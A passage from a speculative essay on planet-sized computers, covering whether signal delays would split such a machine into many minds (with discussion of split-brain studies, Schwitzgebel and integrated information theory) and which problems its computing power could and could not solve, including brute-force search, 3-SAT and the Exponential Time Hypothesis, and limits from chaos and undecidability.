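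Long delays also limit what a slow layer can do. On Earth, a global coordinator could detect a mistake on the far side of the planet and send a correction within a tenth of a second. Around the black hole, the same exchange would take more than six years, so the coordinator could only set general aims and leave the regions to interpret them.

The workshop favoured methods that need little contact between regions. In an evolutionary search, each region tries many solutions, keeps the best and occasionally swaps some with other regions. The failure of one region hardly matters, and separate regions are likely to try different things. Another option is a set of specialised programs that each handle one kind of problem and occasionally exchange summaries. A swarm with delays of years would have few alternatives to these methods, while the builders of a planet-sized computer could choose them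 for convenience. Curtis and colleagues add that specialised programs are a poor choice for building a single coherent mind.

Some of the workshop's proposals deal with problems that a solid planet does not have. For example, the satellites in a swarm keep moving past one another, so the workshop considered holding data in a fixed place by having each satellite pass it to the one behind. This would use a good deal of power, and a solid planet would not need to do it because its data can stay where it is.

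They also suggest sending large amounts of data by courier. A satellite loaded with memory takes much longer than a radio signal to arrive, but it may carry so much that it delivers more bits per second. A courier on a circular orbit of radius R around a mass M breaks even with a link carrying C bits per second when its load is

I = 2πC√(R³/GM)

The time of one orbit is 2π times the square root. At one parsec (3.3 light-years) from a black hole of ten million solar masses, an orbit takes about 30,000 years, and the courier breaks even at about 10^21 bytes.

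A capsule orbiting just above the Earth's surface would circle the planet in 84 minutes. In that time, a link of a trillion bits per second could send about 5 × 10^15 bits, which would fit in a speck of Drexler's carbon-chain memory a tenth of a millimetre wide. For larger amounts of data, the capsule would be faster. Sending the contents of a cubic centimetre of that memory through the link would take 160 years, while a capsule could carry it to the other side of the planet in 42 minutes.

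Couriers might therefore be useful even on a planet, for moving archives that nobody needs quickly. But more links could be added instead. Two million side by side would match the capsule, and at the width Sandberg assumes, the bundle would be less than a millimetre thick. Adding cables would be harder in a swarm, because they would have to withstand large strains and survive every change of course by the pieces they connect.

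## Whether a planetary mind would be one mind or many

If each processor in a planet-sized computer took one step per nanosecond, it would take 42 million steps in the time a signal needs to cross the planet, so the computer's regions would do nearly all their thinking without input from one another. Some writers conclude that the computer would break up into many minds. Others reply that the parts of a human brain also do much of their work independently. The two sides often mean different things by "one mind", and a planet could be one mind in some of these senses and many in others.

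### Four kinds of unity

The parts of a system share a goal if they are trying to bring about the same outcome. They share memory if each can use what the others have learned. They make joint decisions if they settle on one course of action and all follow it.

The fourth kind of unity is a single stream of experience. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, describe someone who sees a red book and a green tree, hears birds singing and feels faintly hungry at the same time. If four people each had one of these experiences, nobody would experience the combination.

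A system can be unified in some ways but not in others. A parliament makes joint decisions even though its members want different things. Rival traders who watch the same price feed share information but not goals. The cells of a resistance movement may share a goal but know nothing about one another's plans. Someone with severe amnesia cannot remember the last hour but still sees and hears as one person.

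Delay affects joint decisions most directly, especially when machines can fail. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) cites a 1985 theorem that a single failure can stop a group of computers from ever reaching agreement. The theorem applies to networks in which messages can take any length of time, so nobody can tell a slow machine from a failed one. The problem is less serious on a planet where signals arrive within a known time, because a missing reply soon reveals the failure.

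### The argument that fast minds drift apart

The case against a single planetary mind has five steps:

1. The parts of the planet think much faster than humans, perhaps a million times faster.
2. Signals take at least 42 milliseconds to cross the planet.
3. A part that sends a question to the far side therefore waits almost a subjective day for the answer.
4. Meanwhile, the parts have different experiences and reach different conclusions.
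5. If these differences grow faster than messages can remove them, the parts end up with different beliefs and goals, and the planet contains many minds.

In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Keith Henson doubts that so large a machine could "be of one mind", and he extends the argument to cultures. Magellan's expedition was out of touch for three years, but fibre-optic cables are now drawing the world towards a single culture. Henson expects people who run as software to keep speeding up, because quick thinking is attractive and each person has to keep up with the others.

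Henson estimates that, for a mind sped up a millionfold, a signal's round trip would take three subjective days to the other side of the Earth and 2,169 years to the far side of the Earth's orbit. Both figures are too high. The first should be about a day and a half along the surface, or a day straight through the planet, and the second about 63 years. His argument still counts strongly against a computer built around the Sun, since 63 years is most of a lifetime, but much less against a planet-sized one, because cultures rarely split over a day's delay.

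Henson also asks how many fast people could talk comfortably with one another. If they can tolerate a delay of two subjective seconds, they must live within 300 metres of one another. He imagines 28 million of them on a sphere of that width, deep in the ocean for cooling. Each tenfold increase in speed cuts the population to a hundredth, so a community a hundred times faster would have 2,800 members. At the 20 kilowatts per person he assumes, an Earth-sized surface at 300 kelvin could support about 400,000 of the larger communities. Messages between them would take about a subjective day, so they could still share a government.

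Jacob Cannell, who writes about artificial intelligence, applies the delay ratio to whole societies, counting a neuron's millisecond as one step. When messengers took months to cross a continent, the ratio was over a billion, and languages split because new ideas arose locally faster than they could spread. Today's networks have cut the ratio to a few hundred, and cultures seem to be converging. A millionfold speed-up would raise it to about 10^8, which Cannell compares with the Roman Empire and the United States before the telegraph. A billionfold speed-up would raise it to about 10^11, as in prehistory.

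The first comparison is too pessimistic. A ratio of 10^8 corresponds to a delay of 28 hours for a person, much less than the ten days or so the Pony Express took to carry a letter from Missouri to California. The second is more convincing, because a mind running a billion times faster than ours would wait 2.7 subjective years for a reply from the far side of the Earth, nearly as long as Magellan's crew were away.

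Cannell thinks physics rules out Jupiter brains, and that a computer 10^10 times smaller than a planet would probably be better than the planet. If that means 10^10 times smaller by volume, the computer would be a ball about 6 kilometres wide, which light could cross in 20 microseconds. It would certainly be better for a mind that had to think quickly as a whole, but it could erase only about one bit for every 4.6 million that the planet could, and it would have far less room for memory. It would also be too wide for a single mind running a million times faster than a human. By Sandberg's rule that a human-speed mind can be at most 30,000 kilometres wide, a mind that filled this ball could run only about 5,000 times faster than a human.

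Cannell also says that the brains of humans, elephants and whales all stopped growing at around the same size, although a whale could easily carry a bigger one. He attributes this to slower communication in larger brains. But a sperm whale's brain is nearly six times as heavy as a human's, and nerve signals travel about three million times slower than light. Whale brains are therefore weak evidence about the best size for a computer that uses light.

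### Does time apart create separate goals?

The fourth step of the drift argument is easy to accept, but the fifth is much less certain. People who spend a day apart do not usually become strangers. Software could also keep an exact copy of its goals and check it for errors, which people cannot do. Regions that learned different things might still interpret the same goal differently, just as two judges can read the same law and reach opposite verdicts.

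The first step is a design choice, because a region could run slowly or pause while it waited for an answer. One reader of Henson's essay pointed out that Magellan's backers did not sit idle for three years, and that a mind a thousand times faster could manage a thousand times as many projects. Entangled particles could not remove the delay, although other readers hoped they would. Their measured states are linked at any distance, but measuring one particle does not change the statistics of the other's results.

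A region that waited to consult the far side of the planet could lose to a competitor that acted at once. Henson gives the example of share-trading firms that moved their computers into buildings near a network hub in Manhattan, because a few microseconds could decide who profited from a trade. But regions with the same goals would have no reason to race each other, so the pressure to act quickly is most likely to divide a planet whose regions already have different goals.

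### Slow levels above fast ones

Sandberg replies that human minds already work with internal delays, since their slow higher levels guide fast lower ones. People feel that they consciously start their actions in real time, although the actions begin several hundred milliseconds before people are aware of them. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could have more levels and longer delays and still experience itself as one mind.

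This comparison works best if the lower levels are simple. The circuit that makes a person blink can't reconsider its aims, even if it has a quarter of a second to spare. But a fast region of a planet could contain whole minds, which would experience a day between instructions and could use it to make their own plans. The planet would then be more like a company whose head office writes to its branches once a day. The company may act as one, but its employees have separate minds. Builders who wanted a single mind could keep the fast regions as simple as reflexes, but the slow levels would then have to do the difficult thinking.

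Curtis and colleagues also treat unity as a matter of design. They call a Dyson Mind coherent if its parts stay bound together as a single entity. An incoherent one is more like an ecosystem of agents that sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete. It could still show collective memory and purpose, as an ant colony or humanity does. A coherent mind could also set aside part of itself to be incoherent.

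They suggest that a coherent mind may have no maximum size "provided the architecture can adapt to ever-growing latency constraints", but whether any architecture can do so is disputed. Adaptation is most plausible for shared goals, which need few messages, and least plausible for decisions that depend on fresh information from every part of the mind.

Curtis and colleagues identify slow construction as another threat to unity, besides the speed of light. Builders would have to add to a swarm piece by piece over tens of thousands of years and keep the same purpose throughout. An Earth-sized computer would face the same problem, because converting the planet in place could take tens or hundreds of thousands of years. The first regions might be following very old plans by the time the last ones started work.

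### What split brains show

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres of the brain. Each hemisphere sees the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and usually only the left hemisphere can speak. In the classic experiments, patients shown an object on their left said they had seen nothing, yet picked out the correct object with their left hand.

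de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, review this research and describe a patient who played a guessing game with himself. Experimenters flashed a digit to his right hemisphere. He guessed aloud, using his left hemisphere, and his left hand pointed up or down until he said the right number. This looks like two minds reaching a joint answer through a slow channel, although he may have known the answer all along and had trouble saying it.

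Other results fit better with one mind. Split-brain patients can report where a light flashed anywhere in the visual field, in speech or with either hand. Most behave normally in daily life and say they feel unchanged. The hemispheres may exchange information through deeper parts of the brain that the surgeons leave intact, or through small movements of the eyes and face. Each hemisphere also has some control over both arms. De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from opposing camps, agree that the evidence does not yet show whether a split brain contains one conscious subject or two.

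A very small connection may be enough to prevent the split. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared a man who had kept about one centimetre of his corpus callosum with three patients who had none left. In one test, an experimenter touched a finger of the blindfolded patient, who had to indicate the matching place on the other hand. One of the three fully split patients succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts, but in all 26 when she could answer with the same hand. The man was right every time in both versions, and also showed no disconnection in tests of vision and language.

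He is only one patient, and the tests were short. His brain had also had about six years to reorganise, and some patients with similar remnants showed deficits when tested sooner after surgery. Bekir and colleagues suggest that integration may stay nearly complete until the number of remaining fibres falls below a threshold. Brain scans in a companion paper, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, support the idea that a small remnant can be enough.

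A planet might likewise need far fewer long links than its size suggests. But the surgery removes connections rather than slowing them down. A closer comparison would be a person whose hemispheres stay fully connected but receive each other's signals an hour late, and nobody has tested such a person.

Philosophers' accounts of split brains could also apply to a planet. Closer To Truth contrasts Tim Bayne's model, in which a single stream of consciousness switches between the hemispheres, with Elizabeth Schechter's view that there are two subjects. On Bayne's model, a planet could have a single stream of experience that moved from region to region, jumping between opposite sides of the Earth at most 24 times a second.

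### Could a country be conscious?

Schwitzgebel (2014) argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that a conscious being could be very loosely connected. Materialism here is the view that consciousness depends only on how matter is organised. Materialists usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who behaved like humans would be too. Schwitzgebel imagines squid-like aliens whose brains are spread among detachable limbs that communicate by light, and mammoth-like aliens whose heads contain ten million cooperating insects instead of neurons. If these aliens are conscious, then a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and those parts can themselves be animals.

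He then argues that the United States has what materialists usually look for in a conscious being. It pursues goals, responds to threats, monitors itself and speaks to other countries. It has far fewer people (about 300 million) than a brain has neurons (about 100 billion), but each human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. If even one three-hundredth of what those cells receive counts as information from other people, the country has about 10^14 connections between people, roughly as many as a brain has between neurons.

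One objection comes from the philosopher Andy Clark's view that human consciousness depends on fast, high-bandwidth synchrony between neurons. Schwitzgebel answers with planet-sized aliens whose internal signals take hours, and says it would be arbitrary to deny them consciousness if they otherwise behaved like us. This is a good reply to the claim that an hour's delay is too long in itself. But the aliens' other mental processes are also slow, so they may complete few steps while a signal travels. The example therefore doesn't address the drift argument, which is about minds whose parts complete many steps in that time.

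David Chalmers suggested another objection, without endorsing it: the United States as a whole might not be conscious, because its abilities may come mainly from the intelligence of individual people and much less from how they interact. This objection is stronger against a planet of sliding rods, which could perform ten billion operations inside its processors for every exchange between them. Schwitzgebel replies that on several theories of the human brain, specialised subsystems also do most of the processing and share only their results. He says his argument may be a challenge to materialists to find a criterion for consciousness that excludes the United States, and he does not insist that the country is conscious.

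### Slowly lengthening the delay

Suppose the builders of an Earth-sized mind gradually lengthen its internal delays, perhaps by sending signals through longer coils of fibre, while its regions continue to think at human speed. When a round trip takes a second, the regions can still hold a conversation. When it takes a day, they can agree on plans but must handle emergencies alone. When it takes a year, they are like colonies that exchange letters. As the delays grow, their shared memory becomes more out of date and their joint decisions less frequent, but there is no obvious moment at which one mind becomes two.

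Some theories of consciousness imply a moment when one mind would become two. On global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. On integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a whole. *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* applies its limit on signal round-trip times to both theories. If signals take too long to complete a loop, the system loses its unity through "coherence timeout", even though every part still works. Two smaller loops might then each qualify as conscious, so the same matter would support two subjects where there had been one.

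The paper puts the human brain's time limit at 100 to 500 milliseconds. Since a signal has to cross the mind and return within that limit, a mind with the same limit could be 15,000 to 75,000 kilometres wide, so the Earth would fit. The conscious part of a planetary mind might also be a small region from the start, in which case longer delays across the planet would not affect it.

The human brain's time limit may not apply to every mind. *Causal Event Networks* (2014) suggests that a conscious system may be able to combine information over any length of time, and that more powerful brains could spread their processing over longer periods. If so, longer delays within the planet would slow its stream of experience without dividing it.

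Integrated information theory also holds that when one integrated system contains another, only the one that integrates the most information is conscious. If the fast regions of a planet were more integrated than the whole, only the regions would have experiences, even if the planet acted as one. The planet's consciousness could also end abruptly as the signal delay grew, with no change in what the planet did. Schwitzgebel finds this kind of result hard to believe. He points out that under the same rule, one extra ballot in a sufficiently complex election could make every voter unconscious.

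An early version of the theory allowed smaller minds to exist within a larger one. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Giulio Tononi modelled two hemispheres as a single highly integrated system. Cutting the connections between them left two smaller systems, plus a much weaker one that included both hemispheres and their common inputs. A planet with slow links might similarly have many vivid local minds and one faint global one, though under the later rule only the local ones would count.

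### Copies that exchange memories

Suppose that two identical minds on opposite sides of the Earth exchange all their new memories once a second. At human speed, each lacks only the other's last second of experience, plus the 42 milliseconds or more that the memories take to travel. They share goals and nearly all their memories, and can easily make joint decisions. But they still seem to be two streams of experience with a shared past, because if one burns a hand, the other feels nothing until the next exchange, and then remembers a pain that it did not feel at the time.

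If the copies ran a million times faster, each would live through more than 11 subjective days between exchanges, so they would be more like close friends who wrote often. Even at human speed, a thousand copies would together produce nearly 17 minutes of memories every second. Human senses take in about a billion bits per second, so a link carrying a trillion bits per second could transmit everything the copies sensed. But each copy would have to absorb all those memories as fast as they arrived, or ignore most of them.

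### Questions of fact and questions of words

Cannell and Sandberg disagree less than they seem to. Cannell asks whether a planet could think as one mind at the highest speed its parts allow, while Sandberg asks whether it could think as one mind at all. Both could be right, since a planet might be able to think as one mind only at a lower speed.

Researchers could use much smaller networks to answer two factual questions: how fast regions drift apart under a given delay, and how many links they need to stay in agreement. They could slow the messages between learning programs and measure how far the programs' goals diverge. Once everyone agrees on what 400,000 communities with a common government share, whether to call them "one mind" is a question of wording.

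Some questions about experience may also be about what words mean. Bayne and Chalmers defend the thesis that all of a subject's experiences at one time must be unified. *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) argues that the thesis is trivially true on every plausible definition of "subject". If so, we cannot use it to work out how many subjects a planet contains. But if one region is in pain, it is hard to see how a definition could settle whether anything else on the planet feels that pain.

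Asking the planet whether it is one mind or many would not help much. Split-brain patients say they feel unchanged, but the answer usually comes from the hemisphere that can speak. A planet's answer would likewise come from whichever region controlled its speech.

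## What a planetary mind could and could not compute

Whether a planet-sized computer can solve a problem depends much more on the kind of problem than on the size of the planet. An Earth-sized computer with its surface at 300 kelvin can erase about 8 × 10^37 bits per second. If each operation erased one bit, it could run the minds of everyone who has ever lived, hundreds of billions of times over, but it could not guess the 256-bit key that protects an ordinary encrypted file.

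### The cost of a human mind

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how fast a computer must be to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He measured speed in floating-point operations per second, which are calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. He thought 10^15 per second was more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 was below 10 per cent. Both figures assume the computer has the right software, which may be very hard to write.

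One of his methods counts signals between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and he assumed that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Heat sets a rough upper limit, since a brain that uses 20 watts at body temperature cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

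The Earth's heat budget at 300 kelvin could run about 10^16 minds if each used 20 watts, as the brain does. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, so it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules for each. NVIDIA's 2026 chips use 7 × 10^-14 joules for a four-bit operation at their peak rating, so a mind on such chips would need about 70 watts, and the planet could run 3 × 10^15 of them. At the Landauer limit, with one erasure per operation, a mind would need only 3 microwatts, and the planet could run 8 × 10^22. The counts for the chips and the Landauer limit would be a hundred times higher if the brain needed only 10^13 operations per second, or a hundred times lower if it needed 10^17. The 20-watt count would stay the same because it depends only on how much power a brain uses.

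### Bostrom's planetary computer

The best-known use of a planet-sized computer in philosophy is the simulation argument. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argued that at least one of three claims is true: nearly all civilisations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, nearly all that can run such simulations choose not to, or we almost certainly live in one. The argument depends on each simulation using only a small share of a civilisation's resources, because if one simulated history used most of them, there would be few simulations even if every civilisation wanted one.

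To show that ancestor simulations would use little of an advanced civilization's computing power, Bostrom considered a computer with the mass of a large planet that performs 10^42 operations per second. He credited the figure to Bradbury, who had proposed the Matrioshka brain, and offered it as a lower bound because it relies only on mechanisms that engineers already understand.

Bostrom's figure of 10^42 operations per second probably comes from the power of a star, not the mass of a planet. He also mentions Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube that performs 10^21 instructions per second. If each cube is a cubic centimetre, the 10^21 cubes needed to reach 10^42 would fit in a ball 62 kilometres in radius, and an Earth full of them would reach 10^48. But Drexler's design, which computes with sliding rods, performs about 10^16 instructions per joule, so each cube uses 100,000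 watts, and 10^21 cubes use about a quarter of the Sun's output. *Astronomical Waste*, another Bostrom essay from 2003, gives the same 10^42 as the computing power available from a star with a planet-sized computing structure.

An Earth-sized planet that performed 10^42 operations per second, erasing one bit in each, would need a surface temperature of about 6,900 kelvin, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun and too hot for any solid to survive. This rate is 12,000 times what the surface would allow at 300 kelvin, and the allowed rate grows as the cube of the temperature, so the surface would have to be 23 times as hot.

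Jupiter has about 120 times the Earth's surface area, so a Jupiter-sized computer would need a surface temperature of only about 1,400 kelvin. This is below Freitas's 2,000-kelvin limit for nanorobots but above the temperatures at which simulated molecular gears failed. "Large planet" describes Jupiter better than the Earth, so the figure for one is just about defensible if each operation erases only one bit. If each operation erased 100 bits, even a Jupiter-sized computer would need a surface temperature of 6,500 kelvin.

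Bigger radiators could keep an Earth-sized computer at 300 kelvin, but they would need 12,000 times the Earth's surface area. A thin disc radiating from both sides would need a radius of a million kilometres, more than twice the distance to the Moon. The computer would also need 17,000 times the power the Earth receives in sunlight.

Reversible computing would help more, but only if the processors seldom exchanged results. The slowed planet of sliding rods performs 3 × 10^47 operations per second at 300 kelvin, 300,000 times Bostrom's figure. But reversible processors lose their advantage whenever they exchange results, and an Earth-sized surface at 300 kelvin allows only about 3 × 10^37 exchanges per second. If every signal across a synapse counted as one exchange, a brain would need up to 10^15 per second, and the planet could run about 3 × 10^22 brains, fewer than the 8 × 10^22 that an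 ideal irreversible machine could run. The planet could run more if each processor handled a large piece of a brain, so that most signals stayed inside one processor.

### What a simulated history would cost

Bostrom estimates that simulating human history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. He multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. The low figure for a brain is scaled up from Hans Moravec's estimate of the computation needed to do the retina's work, and the high one is based on the number of synapses. Multiplying these numbers gives 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations, more than ten times his published figures.

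Neither that slip nor the heat limit weakens his argument much, because it does not depend on 10^42 operations per second. An Earth-sized computer running at 300 kelvin and the Landauer limit could perform 1.5 × 10^37 operations in a fifth of a second. At the efficiency of 2026 chips, it would need less than two months. A civilisation with one such planet could still simulate its ancestors many times.

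However, the operation count does not account for the order of events. Nobody can simulate a person's life before the lives of that person's parents, so a simulation that starts 200,000 years ago has to run through those years in order. At a million times real speed, this would take 73 days, however powerful the computer was. The planet could run many histories side by side but could not finish any one of them in a fraction of a second.

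The total also covers only brains. Bostrom argues that the simulators could fill in the rest of the world roughly and add detail only where somebody was looking. This gets harder as the simulated people build better instruments and computers of their own, because the simulators must also do any computing those computers do. Simulating a society that built a planet-sized computer would take at least as much computing as that computer did.

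### Independent pieces and long chains

A planet-sized computer is best at problems that split into pieces with short answers. Solving chess completely would be near the limit of what it could do. The computer scientist John Tromp has estimated that there are about 4.8 × 10^44 legal chess positions. The computer would work backwards from finished games and mark each position as a win, a loss or a draw. The planet's 10^49 bits of molecular memory could hold the results. If each position took 10,000 bit erasures, the job would take about 1,900 years at 300 kelvin, or 50 years at 1,000 kelvin. Go has about 2 × 10^170 positions, which is too many for the planet to solve this way.

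A planet's size hardly helps with a long calculation whose steps must be done one after another. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle that required squaring a number about 80 trillion times, keeping only the remainder after each squaring. He expected it to take 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot finished in 2019 after about three and a half years on one home computer. A planet full of the same processors, following the same method, would have taken just as long, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

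But a planet might be able to avoid most of these steps, because brute force can sometimes make a shortcut practical. Anyone who knows the prime factors of the puzzle's 2,000-bit divisor can skip almost all the squaring. By standard estimates, finding them takes about 2^112 steps on an ordinary computer, which a planet could do in less than a second even if each step erased 10,000 bits.

### Search that grows exponentially

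In other problems, each extra part doubles the number of possible answers. A key of n bits, for example, has 2^n possible values. If testing one value took 10,000 erasures, the planet could try every 128-bit key in about 12 hours, but it would need about 5 × 10^35 years to try every 256-bit key.

At 8 × 10^37 erasures per second and one erasure per count, the planet could count to about 2^151 in a year. A second planet would raise this only to 2^152. Reversible computing suits this kind of search because each processor can work alone, but a reversible planet would still reach only about 2^183. Even Lloyd's limit of 3 × 10^75 operations per second would bring the total to only 2^276.

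Quantum computers would help, because they can use Grover's algorithm to search N possibilities in about √N steps. They can't try all the answers at once. The steps have to follow one another, and splitting the search among k machines makes it only √k times faster. A group of machines can therefore search roughly as many possibilities as the total number of steps they take multiplied by the number each machine takes. If each step erased one bit and each machine took a billion steps per second, a year's budget of erasures would cover about 2^206 possibilities. The number searched grows as the square of the time allowed, but a 256-bit key would still take tens of millions of years.

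A better algorithm can be worth more than a planet. The table gives the largest problem of size n that could be finished in a year by a 100-megawatt site of 2026 chips and by an Earth-sized computer at 300 kelvin, counting one chip operation or one bit erasure as a step:

| Steps needed | Example | Chip site | Earth-sized computer | Gain from a second planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | Trying every answer | 95 | 151 | 1 |
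| 1.618^n | 3-SAT, by a 1985 method | 137 | 217 | 1.4 |
| 1.307^n | 3-SAT, by the best method before October 2026 | 246 | 390 | 2.6 |
| 2^√n | Some route problems on flat maps | 9,100 | 22,800 | 300 |
| n³ | Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers | 3.5 billion | 1.4 × 10^15 | 26 per cent |

A planet that solved 3-SAT by trying every answer would need about 10^72 times as much computing power to match one that used the 1.307^n method.

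### Hard problems in late 2026

3-SAT is the standard example of a hard search problem. It consists of yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions. Each condition specifies answers to up to three of the choices and is met if at least one of those answers is chosen. For a party, one condition might be "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carl". The task is to find out whether any set of choices meets every condition. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the 1985 method in the table, whose running time grows by a factor of about 1.618, the golden ratio, with each extra choice.

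The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was the conjecture that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Researchers used it to argue that hundreds of other problems are hard. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic proved it false. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's method solves 3-SAT in about

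2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where O stands for an unknown constant factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary proof of 18 pages, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The difference would not matter to a planet-sized computer. Even if the constant were 1 and a problem had as many choices as the Earth has atoms (about 2^166), the exponent would be about 0.57n with base-2 logarithms, higher than the 0.39n of the older 1.307^n method. The real constants are far larger. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every answer unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 choices or conditions.

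In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved the algorithm. In the easiest case, with as many conditions as choices, the improved version overtakes the older methods at about 2^420 conditions. Writing them down at one atom each would take the atoms of 10^76 Earths. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm built in the same general way can beat the older methods on every kind of 3-SAT problem below about 2^6,000 choices, so better constants alone will not make this approach practical.

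The new method doesn't speed up some other hard problems. Fortnow gives two examples: choosing numbers from a list of n that add up to a target, and finding the shortest tour of n cities. Translating these problems into 3-SAT adds too many choices for the method to help, so the best methods still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for the first and 2^n for the second. In a year, the planet could guarantee an answer for about 300 numbers or 150 cities.

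The table's figures are for worst cases. Real problems often have a structure that lets a program rule out most answers without trying them. In 2006 a team using ordinary computers found a tour of 85,900 points in the layout of a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. A planet-sized computer would often do much better than the table suggests, but nobody could guarantee that in advance.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose falling back on a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. For 3-SAT, it implies that no method can reduce the exponent to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.9. They proved that most arguments based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis survive with slightly smaller exponents. A method taking 2^(n^0.9) steps would refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis too, but it would be faster than the 1.307^n method only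 above about 13,500 choices. The planet could not solve worst-case problems of that size with either method.

A larger question is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, n, such as n³. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check that quickly. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check but may be hard to find. 3-SAT is in NP, and a method that solved it in n³ steps would give similarly fast methods for every other problem in the class. The planet could then handle problems with sizes in the trillions instead of the hundreds. But a proof that P equals NP would not by itself make the planet more useful. If the best method took n^100 steps, a year's computation would cover only problems of size 2.

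By late November 2026, nobody had published a proof that P and NP are equal or that they differ. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved an algebraic version of the conjecture that they differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that his confidence in the conjecture fell from 97 to 95 per cent after the October refutation and rose to 96 after these proofs. Five days after the proofs, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported speculation about unpublished results.

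The algebraic theorem concerns the permanent, a sum over every way of choosing one number from each row and column of a square table. It shows that the number of steps needed to compute the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's width. If the unknown constant in this bound is 1, the guaranteed minimum for a table 150 numbers wide is only thousands of steps, while the best known method takes about 2^150. Mathematicians can therefore prove that the problem becomes hard for large enough tables, but not that a table of this size would be hard for a planet-sized computer.

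### Limits that more computing does not lift

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists the theoretical limits on any artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost everything. Its rough threshold is what tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could do by working on one problem for ten years. A planet that ran 10^16 human minds would have enough for hundreds of billions of such groups. But besides the limits of physics and complexity, the list includes several that extra minds would not remove.

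The precision of measurements would limit what a planetary mind could predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors doubled every two days, measuring everything twice as precisely would extend a forecast by two days, and measuring it a thousand times more precisely would extend it by about 20. The real atmosphere is less predictable, because errors in small eddies grow much faster and spread to larger ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this limits forecasts to a few weeks, however small the starting errors are. A bigger computer could make better use of the measurements but could not make them more precise. For the same reason, a simulation of human history would produce a plausible history but would almost certainly not reproduce the actual one.

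Lost information is another limit. English carries about one bit per letter, so a lost sentence of 150 letters has about 2^150 plausible versions. The planet could count through that many in under a year, but without further evidence it could not tell which one somebody had written.

Genewein and colleagues make a similar point with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. No agent does better on average over all computable worlds. But even AIXI has to explore, and it makes mistakes until it has seen enough. It also cannot be built, and small improvements to crude approximations take rapidly growing amounts of computing. With a year's worth of erasures, the planet could run every program of up to 150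 bits, about 19 characters of text, for one step each.

Experiments take time too. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a mind running a million times faster than a human would wait five million subjective years for the result. Simulations could replace some experiments, and a planet-sized computer could run very large ones. Exact simulations of quantum systems are the hardest for an ordinary computer, because each added particle doubles the memory they need. At 64 bits per number, 10^49 bits could hold the complete state of only 156 particles with two states each. A quantum computer would avoid this problem, and chemists often get good answers from approximations. Simulating a patient's whole body would also require measurements of that body, which have to be taken from the patient.

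Genewein and colleagues caution that we can rarely tell from these limits whether a particular goal, such as curing ageing, is possible. Curing ageing might take one five-year trial or a thousand, and nobody knows how far good simulations could shorten the work.

The last limit on a planetary mind is logical. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Even very small programs can be hard to predict. A Turing machine is a theoretical computer that follows a short table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. Among the two-symbol machines with five internal states that eventually stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps, as a group of mostly amateur researchers proved in 2024. With six states, at least one machine stops only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. A planet-sized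 computer could run that machine for as long as the planet lasted without reaching the final step.
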